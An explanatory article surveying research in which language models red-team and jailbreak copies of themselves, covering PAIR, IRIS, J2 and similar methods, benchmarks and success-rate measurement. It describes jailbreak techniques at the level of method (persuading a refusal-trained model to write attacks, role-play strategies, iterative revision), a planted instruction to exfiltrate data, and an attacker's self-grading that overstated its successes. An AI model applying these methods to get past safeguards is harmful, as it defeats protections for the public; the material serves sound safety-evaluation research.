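# Language models that red-team and jailbreak copies of themselves

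## What it means for a model to attack a copy of itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, billions of numbers learned in training that stay fixed while people use the model. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and they need to know where this refusal training fails. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, with the aim of protecting its owner or the public.

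*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot, because human red-teamers are slow and expensive. The question-writer and the chatbot both ran on DeepMind's Gopher, with different prompts. In many later systems, the attacker (the model that writes the adversarial input) and the target (the model that receives it) are also the same model or closely related models. This similarity may make the attack more or less effective, and there are serious arguments for each possibility.

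### One set of weights, two conversations

A model keeps nothing between one call and the next. A chat seems continuous only because the software resends the whole history at every turn. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) expresses the probability of a response as a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), where each factor is the probability of one token given all the text before it. Each factor depends only on that text and the model's weights.

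One model can hold two separate conversations. It is the attacker in the first, which opens with instructions to write attacks, and the target in the second, which opens with the ordinary instructions of an assistant or with none. A short program gives the attacker's message to the target as a user message, then gives the target's reply to the attacker in the same way.

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) writes a model's answer to a conversation X as F(X), and the attacker as F(X_human; X_info; X). The function F is the same in both, but the attacker has two stretches of conversation before X. X_human persuades the model to help with red-teaming, and X_info briefs it on technique.

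"Copy" is a loose word here, because one server can handle both conversations in turn without a second set of weights. The attacker has no access to the target's computation and sees only the text the target writes, as an unrelated model would. Any advantage or handicap specific to attacking a copy has to come from the shared weights.

### The attack loop

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, planted in material the model reads or in a lower-ranking message, that overrides what the model's developer or user told it to do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of an automated attacker, gives the example of an email or web page with a planted instruction to upload sensitive data to an outside server. The technical paper on the same system, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026),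 classifies this as an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user's own message is meant to override the developer's higher-ranking instructions.

Jailbreaks are meant to elicit harmful content, but *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that an injection can be meant to produce anything the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language. The paper adds that injections are harder to automate because no single grader covers so wide a range of goals.

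Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR, has the basic loop in a very plain form:

1. **Goal.** A person or a benchmark names the behaviour to elicit.
2. **Attack.** The attacker writes a candidate prompt aimed at that goal.
3. **Response.** The target answers the prompt, without any history of earlier attempts.
4. **Judgement.** A judge, which may be a model, a trained classifier or a simple program, decides whether the attack succeeded.
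5. **Revision.** After a failure, the program returns the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

The attacker keeps a record of everything it has tried, while the target starts afresh with each prompt. In PAIR, the attacker also writes an assessment of each new candidate against the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues run 30 conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so the target receives no more than 90 prompts per goal. Fewer and longer conversations would give the attacker more chance to refine one idea.

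Some later designs let the attacker talk to the target over several turns before the judge evaluates the result. Another, by Wallace and colleagues, gives the attacker a tool that runs the target and can return both its reply and the probabilities it assigned to each token. An outsider using a public chatbot would not normally see these probabilities.

### Requests, judges and success rates

To compare attacks, researchers need a common set of goals. Several studies take theirs from *HarmBench*, a public benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it by using GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then writing by hand requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. The requests cover subjects including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment,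 misinformation and copyright infringement. They removed or altered requests that people might well make for innocent reasons.

Of the text behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning the request is self-contained. Kritz and colleagues use these 200. Another 100 come with a background text that makes the request more specific, and the last 100 ask for copyrighted material.

In HarmBench, the attack method generates test prompts for each behaviour, the target answers them, and a classifier marks the answers. For everything but copyright, the classifier is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. It counts an attack as successful if the target exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to, so a malicious program that does not run still counts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the benchmark's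 main purpose as measuring how robustly a model refuses under adversarial pressure. This is narrower than measuring danger, because a successful attack shows only that the target failed to refuse, and its answer may be useless to a criminal.

Researchers summarise such tests in an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals for which an attack worked, as decided by a judge. The definition hides a good deal. HarmBench's formula for one behaviour is an average over test prompts:

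ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target's answer, and c is 1 if the classifier finds behaviour y in the answer and 0 otherwise. A loop that stops at its first success is usually scored per goal rather than per prompt, so a success on the 90th attempt counts the same as one on the first.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts, the number of responses per request in one study they examine, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and rates from studies that allowed different numbers of attempts are not directly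 comparable.

Then there is the judge. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. They imagine two targets with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each, one target appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. They also cite work on self-preference, a bias in model judges towards text of their own. This is an obvious worry when the judge comes from the same model as the attacker or the target, and a reason to bring in an outside judge.

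### Four degrees of sharing

Writers use "attacking itself" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what the two sides have in common.

In the strictest case, the attacker and the target have identical weights and differ only in their instructions. Kritz and colleagues' J2 method works this way when it uses a model to attack itself. A prepared conversation makes a refusal-trained model act as the attacker, and the same model without that conversation is the target.

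*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which also uses one set of weights but trains it in both roles. The attacker receives a seed request s and an instruction I_A, and samples an attack y_A from π_θ(· | s, I_A). The defender (the usual name for a target in training) receives y_A and its own instruction I_D, and samples a response from π_θ(· | y_A, I_D). Both roles use the same weights θ, so whatever the model learns in one role alters it in the other. Each role also writes out private reasoning, which the program hides from the opponent.

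The attacker and defender can instead start as copies of the same model and then train separately. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen version of the AdvGame system starts both from Qwen2.5-7B, and each then learns from its own rewards. OpenAI's GPT-Red has the same relation to GPT-5.5, the model it started from.

The attacker and target are most loosely related when they only belong to the same model family. For example, Wallace and colleagues prompt GPT-5.5, without any special training, to attack GPT-5.1. Models in one family come from the same developer but don't necessarily have the same weights, so results from such a pair are only indirect evidence of what happens when the weights are identical.

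### Help, hindrance or neither

Sharing the target's weights may help an attacker with its main difficulty, which is predicting how the target will respond to a given wording. The attacker has an unusually good basis for that prediction because the same function writes the prompt and processes it. A copy is also the closest possible substitute for the target. Researchers who cannot work on a target directly often develop an attack on a substitute and rely on transfer, which is when an attack found on one model also works on another.

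Style may matter as well. Wallace and colleagues describe an attack in which the planted text resembles the target's own reasoning so closely that the target treats it as its own and acts on it. A copy should be able to write in that style without studying it first. One weakness in this argument is that the attacker writes with its goal and instructions in context while the target reads without them, and the same weights can behave very differently on different text. If the hypothesis is right, a copy's advantage should be greatest on the first attempt, before any attacker has learned from the target's replies.

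Being the same model as the target could also make the attacker miss failures. Perez and colleagues warn that biases learned from training data limit both the attacker and the classifier. The attacker favours some subjects and groups of people, so its test cases cluster around them. The problem could be worse when the target is a copy, because subjects that were rare in the training data may also have received little refusal training, and the attacker seldom tests those subjects. A judge from the same model might then overlook the failures that the attacker did find.

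Refusal is a second handicap, since the training that makes the target decline harmful requests also makes the attacker decline to write them. Kritz and colleagues describe attackers that agree at first, then "regret" it and stop. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights during joint training, partly because of refusal and partly because it can entangle the two roles' objectives and bias the search for attacks. Copies with frozen weights avoid the entanglement but can still refuse.

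OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated red-teamers tend to reuse known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. In training, this tendency can end in mode collapse, where the attacker uses only one or a few kinds of attack. Attackers unrelated to the target also repeat themselves, so repetition is a drawback of using a copy only if the copy tends to repeat attacks that its target already resists.

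Alternatively, it may hardly matter whether the attacker is a copy of the target, because willingness, capability and feedback decide the outcome. PAIR can use any two models that accept queries, and Chao and colleagues mostly use Mixtral as the attacker, an open model from a different developer than any of their targets. On this view, a capable unrelated model can learn from a few replies whatever a copy can predict at the outset. Developers can get a willing attacker by persuading a model, as in J2, or by using a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training and stays inside the laboratory. Success would then depend on the attacker's strength and the target's robustness, and using a copy would add nothing.

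The advantages and disadvantages of attacking a copy of oneself might also cancel out. A model could find its copy's common weaknesses quickly but miss the rare ones altogether, so that its overall success rate matched an unrelated model's. Distinguishing this from a true absence of effect requires comparing which attacks succeed, as well as how many.

### Why a high rate against oneself settles nothing

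A model might break its own safeguards on 80 of 100 goals for reasons unrelated to the weights that attacker and target share. If it also succeeds on about 80 goals against every other model of similar robustness, it is a strong attacker. If every competent attacker succeeds on about 80 goals against it, it is a weak target.

Low rates are just as ambiguous. Kritz and colleagues say that a low rate in their own measurements may mean a robust safeguard or an incapable attacker.

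The two explanations can also have a common cause. Weak refusal training makes a model less likely to refuse the attacker role and easier to break as a target, so its success rate against itself would rise for both reasons even if it had no special ability to predict its own replies. The quantity of interest is the same-model effect, which is how much more or less often an attack succeeds because attacker and target are the same model, after allowing for the attacker's strength and the target's robustness. Estimating it requires results for the same attacker against other targets and for the same target against other attackers, with the same goals, budget and judge throughout.

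## Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, three groups of researchers ran experiments in which a model attacked a copy of itself. Only the last group tried to measure whether using the same model as attacker and target helped the attack. The other two had different purposes, but each also tried a second attacker on the same target, so their results provide some evidence on this question.

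### Gopher questions a chatbot made from Gopher

In their 2022 experiment, Perez and colleagues red-teamed Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot version of Gopher. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, to continue text from the internet and other sources. The chatbot is the same model with about a page of text placed before the conversation, describing a polite, knowledgeable assistant and giving a sample exchange. Gopher had no refusal training, so there was little to jailbreak, and the researchers instead looked for questions that drew offensive replies.

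Perez and colleagues used Gopher as the attacker. They gave it a one-line prompt, the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. The prompt did not mention a chatbot or ask for anything provocative. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions, then put each one to the chatbot in a new conversation. The judge was also a version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on people's conversations with chatbots, labelled for offensiveness. It flagged 18,444 replies as offensive, or 3.7%.

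This method is called zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples. The few-shot version adds five of the earlier questions to the prompt as examples. The program draws them at random with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply to a question was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r = 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0. For the supervised version, the researchers trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

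Reinforcement learning then trained the supervised attacker further. The attacker wrote questions, received a reward of −log(1 − r) for each reply, and was updated to increase that reward. To guard against mode collapse, the objective also penalized drift from the attacker's initial word probabilities, with weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the reward.

Perez and colleagues compared 2,598 questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset with the same number from each method. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher score means less variety.

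| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

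Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as the human ones. With the weakest penalty, its questions drew offensive replies more than eleven times as often as zero-shot questions did, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These were small variations on the question of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

This is the earliest example of mode collapse in this line of work. The target did not change during training, so a pattern that worked once kept working, and the training rewarded offensive replies but not novel attacks. Perez and colleagues did not train an unrelated attacker on the same reward for comparison, so the collapse may have nothing to do with shared weights.

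How many weights the attacker shared with the target depended on the method. The zero-shot and few-shot attackers had exactly the target's weights. Supervised training changed every part of the attacker except the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, but it made only one pass over the data in very small steps. For reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the first 64 of Gopher's 80 layers and trained the rest. They write that the frozen layers kept their original values, which would make four-fifths of the attacker's layers identical to the target's. But they also write that this attacker started from the supervised one, whose layers had already changed slightly, so the match may not be exact.

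Perez and colleagues list being able to use the target model to attack itself as one advantage developers have over outsiders. They expect a large overlap between the target's problems and those such an attacker can find. In their example, the attacker asks about an organisation whose email address the chatbot had memorised. The attacker had learned from the same data, so it was likely to bring up the same names. They give only this one example and did not measure the overlap.

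It also has to be weighed against their warning that an attacker's biases narrow the range of its questions. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that even a neglected subject should turn up a few times. They also advise developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones. A test that produces no harmful replies is evidence only about the kinds of question the attacker generated.

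Some of the chatbot's faults came from its prompt, which the attacker did not share, so having the same weights gave the attacker no inside knowledge of them. In one test, the attacker proposed groups of people and questions about them. The chatbot was often offensive about majority groups such as white men, and Perez and colleagues suspect that the wording of its prompt was the cause.

They also checked for failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. The number of failures that people found and Gopher missed would be a better guide to an attacker's blind spots. Even the figure of 37 is hard to interpret, because the people had been talking to different chatbots.

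The closest thing to a control is an appendix experiment that used a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model as the attacker. Its zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the full-sized copy. With few-shot prompts at the same temperature, the rates were 9.8% for the smaller model and 7.7% for the copy, and the smaller model's questions were more varied. In these results, the attacker did not benefit from having exactly the same weights as the target.

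I would not use that result as evidence about prediction, though, because none of these prompts asked the attacker to think about how the target would reply.

The test was unlikely to reveal an ability to predict the reply. The small model's few-shot questions were also more often offensive (16% versus 7%), and offensive questions tend to draw offensive replies. The small model was also a Gopher model, so the test did not include a model from outside that family.

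Later work departs from most of this design. Wallace and colleagues place it among early efforts that either prompted models to attack or trained attackers on narrow goals in few environments. They train GPT-Red against many defenders so that it does not overfit to one. Perez and colleagues had already suggested training the attacker and target together, which Liu and colleagues do with Self-RedTeam.

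### PAIR with Vicuna on both sides

Chao and colleagues' PAIR, from 2023, needs no training. Unlike Gopher, its attacker has a specific goal and sees the target's replies to its earlier attempts. Most of PAIR's targets are chatbots with refusal training. PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot model, took 10 queries on average, while GCG, a rival method that uses the target's weights to search for effective strings of tokens, took about 256,000 per goal.

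The attacker follows one of three sets of instructions, built around role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. Role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. An attacker can evidently depend on one approach without being trained to.

One test compared three attacker models against the same target, Vicuna-13B, with the same 100 goals and query limit. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the goals, Vicuna (attacking a copy of itself) on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%. They averaged 10.0, 20.0 and 28.6 queries per success, respectively.

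Differences between the attackers could explain that order without any same-model effect. Mixtral is about four times Vicuna's size, and Chao and colleagues considered it the best open model of the time. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did badly because it had been trained to refuse and was harder to constrain to the required output format. The gaps are also fairly small for a test of 100 goals. In another of their tests, Mixtral scored 93% against Vicuna, five points higher than in this one.

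Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it seldom labeled harmless replies as jailbreaks, but in a trial on 100 examples it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts had identified. The true success rates may therefore be higher, and their order may be different.

In an appendix, Vicuna attacks seven models, including itself, on 50 goals from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests. The table lists these results next to Mixtral's on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, the set used in the main experiments.

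| Target | Mixtral attacking (JailbreakBench) | Vicuna attacking (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 6% |

Vicuna's attacks succeeded most often against Vicuna itself, but Vicuna was also the easiest target for Mixtral. Vicuna's success rate was 12 points higher than Mixtral's against Vicuna and about 6 points higher on average against the other six targets, though the gap was 14 points against GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the goals differ between the two attackers' columns and a rate cannot go above 100%. It gives no clear sign that a model is better or worse at attacking itself.

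PAIR's results are limited evidence about current models. Chao and colleagues ran many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second query and the attacker repeated itself in very long conversations. Wallace and colleagues, using a newer helpful-only attacker, later found that refining an attack over successive attempts worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when many attempts were allowed.

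Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A small model like Vicuna would therefore be a poor attacker against today's systems. The result also complicates any test of self-attack. A copy always matches its target in capability, so it could outperform a weaker outside model for that reason alone.

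### GPT-4 against GPT-4

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) describes IRIS, a method that relies entirely on a model attacking itself. In the first stage, the model receives a harmful request as the target. If it refuses, the same model, as the attacker, comments on the refusal and rewords the request, for up to four rounds. In the second stage, the target revises its own answer to make it more harmful. The procedure takes at most 13 queries across both roles.

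On 50 AdvBench goals, with a human annotator as the judge, IRIS succeeded on 98% against GPT-4 and 92% against GPT-4 Turbo, using an average of 6.7 and 5.3 queries respectively. When Ramesh and colleagues ran the method twice and counted a goal as achieved if either run succeeded, the rates rose to 100% and 98%. They reported lower rates for PAIR (60% and 44%) and for TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring a branching tree of prompts (74% and 76%). Both methods needed more than 20 queries on average.

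The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the same model. PAIR's attacker here was Vicuna-13B, a far weaker model than GPT-4, so attacker strength also differed. Ramesh and colleagues took the figures for PAIR and TAP from the 2023 paper on TAP instead of rerunning the methods, so those figures are presumably for an older GPT-4 Turbo than the April 2024 version they attacked. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and warn against comparisons of this kind.

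The larger problem is that IRIS has a second stage, which PAIR and TAP do not. With the first stage alone and two trials per goal, IRIS succeeded on 68% of goals against GPT-4 and 54% against GPT-4 Turbo, slightly better than PAIR and worse than TAP. When Ramesh and colleagues skipped the first stage and gave the target a harmless answer to revise, they still jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 80% of goals and GPT-4 on 50%. Much of IRIS's success therefore came from a weakness in how the target revises text, which does not depend on the attacker's insight into its copy.

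Results on Meta's open Llama models varied widely:

- Llama 3 8B: 18%
- Llama 3 70B: 44%
- Llama 3.1 8B: 62%
- Llama 3.1 70B: 94%

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the rise to the better models' ability to follow the method's instructions. That would make them stronger attackers and, in the second stage, more obedient targets. Because the same model plays both roles, the two effects cannot be separated.

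They made one direct attempt to measure what self-attack adds. They gave the final prompts from the first stage to a different model and ran the second stage on it.

| Prompts refined on | Used on GPT-4 | Used on GPT-4 Turbo | Used on Claude 3 Opus | Used on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 78% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 92% | 80% | 92% |

Ramesh and colleagues call the difference between the two GPT models the "self-jailbreak effect". Each model was jailbroken less often by the other's prompts than by its own, with average success rates of 77% and 95%, a gap of 18 points. Each average includes both models once as attacker and once as target, so a difference in their general strength or robustness cannot produce the gap. Of all the early results, this comes closest to estimating the same-model effect.

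The comparison between the two targets is weakened because the attacker had already tested its prompts on one of them. The attacker, GPT-4, revised its prompts in response to refusals from a second copy of GPT-4 and stopped when one succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo then received the finished prompt, with no further revision. Such prompts should work better on the model whose refusals guided the revisions, regardless of which model wrote them.

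PAIR's transfer results show the same kind of loss with an attacker, Mixtral, that shared weights with neither target. Prompts that Mixtral had refined until they worked on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna 71% of the time, and those refined on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 27% of the time. To separate the two explanations, Ramesh and colleagues would have needed GPT-4 to refine prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's live refusals, and GPT-4 Turbo to do the same against GPT-4's. If a gap remained with equal feedback, it would be much better evidence that shared weights matter.

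The Claude results suggest that testing a model only with its own prompts can miss weaknesses. In a preliminary test, Claude 3 models resisted the first stage, so IRIS could not use them against themselves. But prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, followed by the second stage, succeeded against Claude 3 Opus on 80% of goals. The attack depended on these outside prompts, since the second stage alone never succeeded against Opus when it started from a harmless answer, an irrelevant text or a refusal.

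Ramesh and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about the method before publishing, and warn that its prompts may no longer work. The models are also long out of date. Kritz and colleagues' J2 method has since extended the idea.

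## Jailbroken models that attack their own safeguards

IRIS could not get Claude 3 to jailbreak itself, because the Claude models resisted its first stage. Capable models with thorough refusal training make the most interesting attackers, but they refuse to write jailbreaks, so earlier researchers mostly used open models or private ones without safeguards. Kritz and colleagues got around these refusals with J2 ("jailbreaking to jailbreak"), in which a person persuades a refusal-trained model to help with red-teaming, and the model then attacks other models or a copy of itself.

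The work comes from Scale AI, a company that labels training data and tests models for AI developers. The first version appeared in February 2025, and a revision in May added newer models and a test of how self-attack had changed over the previous year.

### How J2 works

A human red-teamer wrote a conversation to persuade the model to red-team, and the program puts it at the start of every attack, whatever the goal or target, followed by a general briefing on technique. Kritz and colleagues tested several versions of the conversation with requests to red-team 40 HarmBench behaviours, and checked each model's next reply for refusal phrases. Longer versions led to fewer refusals. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied after fairly short conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku required much more persuasion. The final version worked on almost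 all the commercial models they tried.

The attacker then works in cycles. In the planning stage, the program gives the attacker a HarmBench behaviour and a strategy, and the attacker works out an approach. In the attack stage, it talks to the target for a set number of turns. In the debrief, GPT-4o reads the conversation and reports whether the attack succeeded and where it fell short. The attacker reads this report, scores itself out of five and states whether another attempt could do better.

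After a failed cycle, the whole record stays in the attacker's conversation. If Cᵢ is the record of cycle i, the attacker's next output is

F(X_human; X_info; C₁; C₂; …; Cᵢ; X)

When the attacker has used up its cycles on one strategy, the program deletes the records of those cycles, keeps the persuasion and the briefing, and starts again with another strategy.

There are nine strategies. Eight set a general approach, such as fiction or technical writing, and the ninth leaves the choice to the attacker.

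The term "self-jailbreaking" can mislead because researchers also use it for a behavior that involves no attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) that refuse fewer harmful requests after harmless training in mathematics or code. Such a model may assume in its reasoning that the user has innocent motives, and then comply. This happens within one conversation, whereas J2 needs two conversations and a person to start the first.

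### Twelve months of self-attack

For the May test, Kritz and colleagues set models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI against copies of themselves. Each attacker tried to elicit 50 HarmBench behaviours, with up to ten cycles for each, and chose its own strategies. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged the results.

Over twelve months of model releases, the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models, 66% for Gemini models and 66% for OpenAI models. The paper does not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but percentage points are much more likely. Each rate is measured out of 50 goals, so the difference between two rates must be a multiple of 2 percentage points, and all three figures are. A relative increase would round to 66% only if the number of successful goals rose from 29 to 48, and both Gemini and OpenAI models would have had to make exactly that jump.

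If the figures are percentage points, the later Gemini and OpenAI models broke their own safeguards on at least 66% of the goals, and the earlier ones on at most 34%.

The cause of the rise is harder to establish. Each new model replaced the old one as both attacker and target, so the figures combine changes in willingness, skill and robustness. The February experiments, in which Kritz and colleagues ran five attackers against GPT-4o on 50 goals, suggest how much the attacker could contribute. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly because it kept refusing, while the October 2024 version succeeded on almost all 50. Because the target was the same, the whole improvement came from the change of attacker. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was willing but less capable, never got beyond 20%.

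Robustness also changes between generations, and not always in the same direction. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested several generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with an evolutionary search that keeps a varied archive of attacks. The success rate was 45.5% against Gemma 2, 68.7% against Gemma 3 and 33.9% against Gemma 4. Attacks evolved on other generations succeeded 44–46% of the time against Gemma 3 but only 14–18% of the time against Gemma 4. A developer can evidently reverse a decline in robustness within one generation, so it would be unsafe to assume that J2's twelve-month trend continued into 2026.

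### Two models against themselves and each other

The February version contains a better test of whether sharing weights matters, although Kritz and colleagues do not present it as one. They ran their two best attackers, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all 200 standard HarmBench behaviours. Each attacked itself, the other and GPT-4o. The last row counts a goal as achieved if either attacker succeeded.

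| Attacker | Against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 24.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 14.5% | 91.0% |
| Either | 96.5% | 29.5% | 98.5% |

Gemini jailbroke itself on 91% of the goals, while Claude jailbroke itself on only 14.5%. By this measure, though, neither model had an advantage or disadvantage in attacking itself. Gemini was the better attacker by 9.5 points against both targets, and the two self-attacks averaged 52.75%, the same as the two attacks on the other model.

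With 200 goals in each cell, chance could hide a true effect of about five points in either direction. The 100% ceiling may also distort the comparison, since Gemini had little room to do better against itself. Comparing odds instead of rates allows for the ceiling and gives self-attack a slight advantage, well within chance. Conversation lengths also differed, with three turns for Gemini and six for Claude, but Kritz and colleagues had chosen them for attacks on GPT-4o, so neither length favoured self-attack.

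Ramesh and colleagues had found an 18-point advantage for prompts that a GPT-4 model used on itself, but the attacker had received feedback only from its copy. In J2, each attacker revised its approach using feedback from the target it was attacking, and the advantage disappeared. This fits well with feedback explaining the earlier gap but doesn't prove it, because the methods and models also differed.

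The bottom row of the table can also be used to check for blind spots. Claude broke itself on 29 of the 200 goals, Gemini broke Claude on 48, and together they covered 59. Gemini found 30 failures that Claude missed, and Claude found 11 that Gemini missed. These two numbers were the same when Gemini was the target, where Gemini broke itself on 182 goals, Claude broke it on 163, and together they covered 193.

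Kritz and colleagues interpret the gain from combining attackers as a sign that models differ in ability. A second run of the same attacker would probably have succeeded on some new goals too, but they did not report one. Even so, 30 extra failures is a lot compared with the 29 that Claude found by attacking itself, and a developer who relied on self-attack alone would have missed them.

The 50-goal experiment includes a third self-attack, GPT-4o on GPT-4o, which did far worse than Gemini's and Claude's attacks on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was willing to help but wrote poor attacks, and Kritz and colleagues suspect their instructions may not have suited it. Being the same model as the target did not make up for that weakness.

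### Stronger attackers and human strategies

By May 2025, attackers were more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of the 200 goals. Human experts had reached 98%, with up to three people spending half an hour each on every goal. o3 was the most successful attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60.5%.

The second figure shows that the same target had many weaknesses a stronger attacker could reach, which Claude's 14.5% against itself did not reveal. The comparison is loose because Kritz and colleagues changed the final judge between the two versions, from one that predated o3 to o3 itself, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 points.

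J2 is also limited because it measures only how far a target gives way to persuasive conversation. A low success rate leaves other kinds of attack untested, and a better attacker might not change that. In the February version, Kritz and colleagues tested J2 on a small Llama model with strengthened safeguards. Gemini's attacks succeeded on 32.5% of the goals, people's attacks on 51.7%, and the best algorithmic method, which searches for effective inputs, on 83.3%.

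Human-written strategies helped the attackers. In the 50-goal experiment, the number of successful jailbreaks grew as the attackers tried more strategies. Giving the attacker one strategy at a time worked better than showing it the whole list and letting it choose. Kritz and colleagues were surprised that the strategies made a marked difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model.

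The attackers in the twelve-month test had to choose their own strategies, so the test probably understates how often a model could jailbreak its copy with expert guidance. But it comes closer to measuring what the models contribute on their own.

### First attempts and later ones

J2 gives little evidence that models are especially good at predicting a copy's replies, an ability that should show most clearly on the first attempt. Kritz and colleagues report that the attacker usually fails in its first cycle, and they call first-attempt success extremely difficult for both people and models. In the trials against GPT-4o, most attackers needed at least six cycles to become useful.

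PAIR got most of its successes on the first or second query, but mainly against weaker models. Against more capable targets, J2's attackers usually had to learn from failed attempts before succeeding.

The test was not a fair trial of whether an attacker can deliberately use predictions of its own behavior, however. The persuasion and the briefing were the same for every target, and the program told the attacker only that it would be talking to another AI model. Without knowing that it faced a copy, the attacker had no reason to consider how it would itself respond. Shared weights could have helped only by accident, for example if the attacker's usual style happened to suit the target. Telling the attacker what it faced, and comparing its first attempts with those of a different, equally capable model, would test the idea properly.

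In one debrief, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the attacker, wrote that the target would discuss a technical subject in academic terms and then withdraw on ethical grounds, and it planned its next attempt around that pattern. Any attentive attacker could have learned this from the same replies, which supports the view that feedback matters more than the attacker's similarity to the target.

Claude's success rate against GPT-4o peaked at six turns and Gemini's at three. In longer conversations, both attackers drifted from their goal to other topics.

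J2's attackers learn only from the text in their context, without any change to their weights. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also updates the attacker's weights during the attack on each goal. With 120 attempts per goal, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% when taking the best of 120 attempts from an unchanged attacker. The method needs only the target's replies.

An attacker that starts as a copy of its target stops being an exact copy after its first update from the target's replies. If learning from those replies helps the attacker enough, a developer may do better to let it change than to keep it identical to the target.

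### Attackers that graded themselves

In the first trials of J2, the attacker judged whether its own attacks had succeeded. Kritz and colleagues checked these judgments by hand and found many false successes. The target's answer often looked alarming but contained nothing harmful, as when it gave made-up instructions in a piece of fiction.

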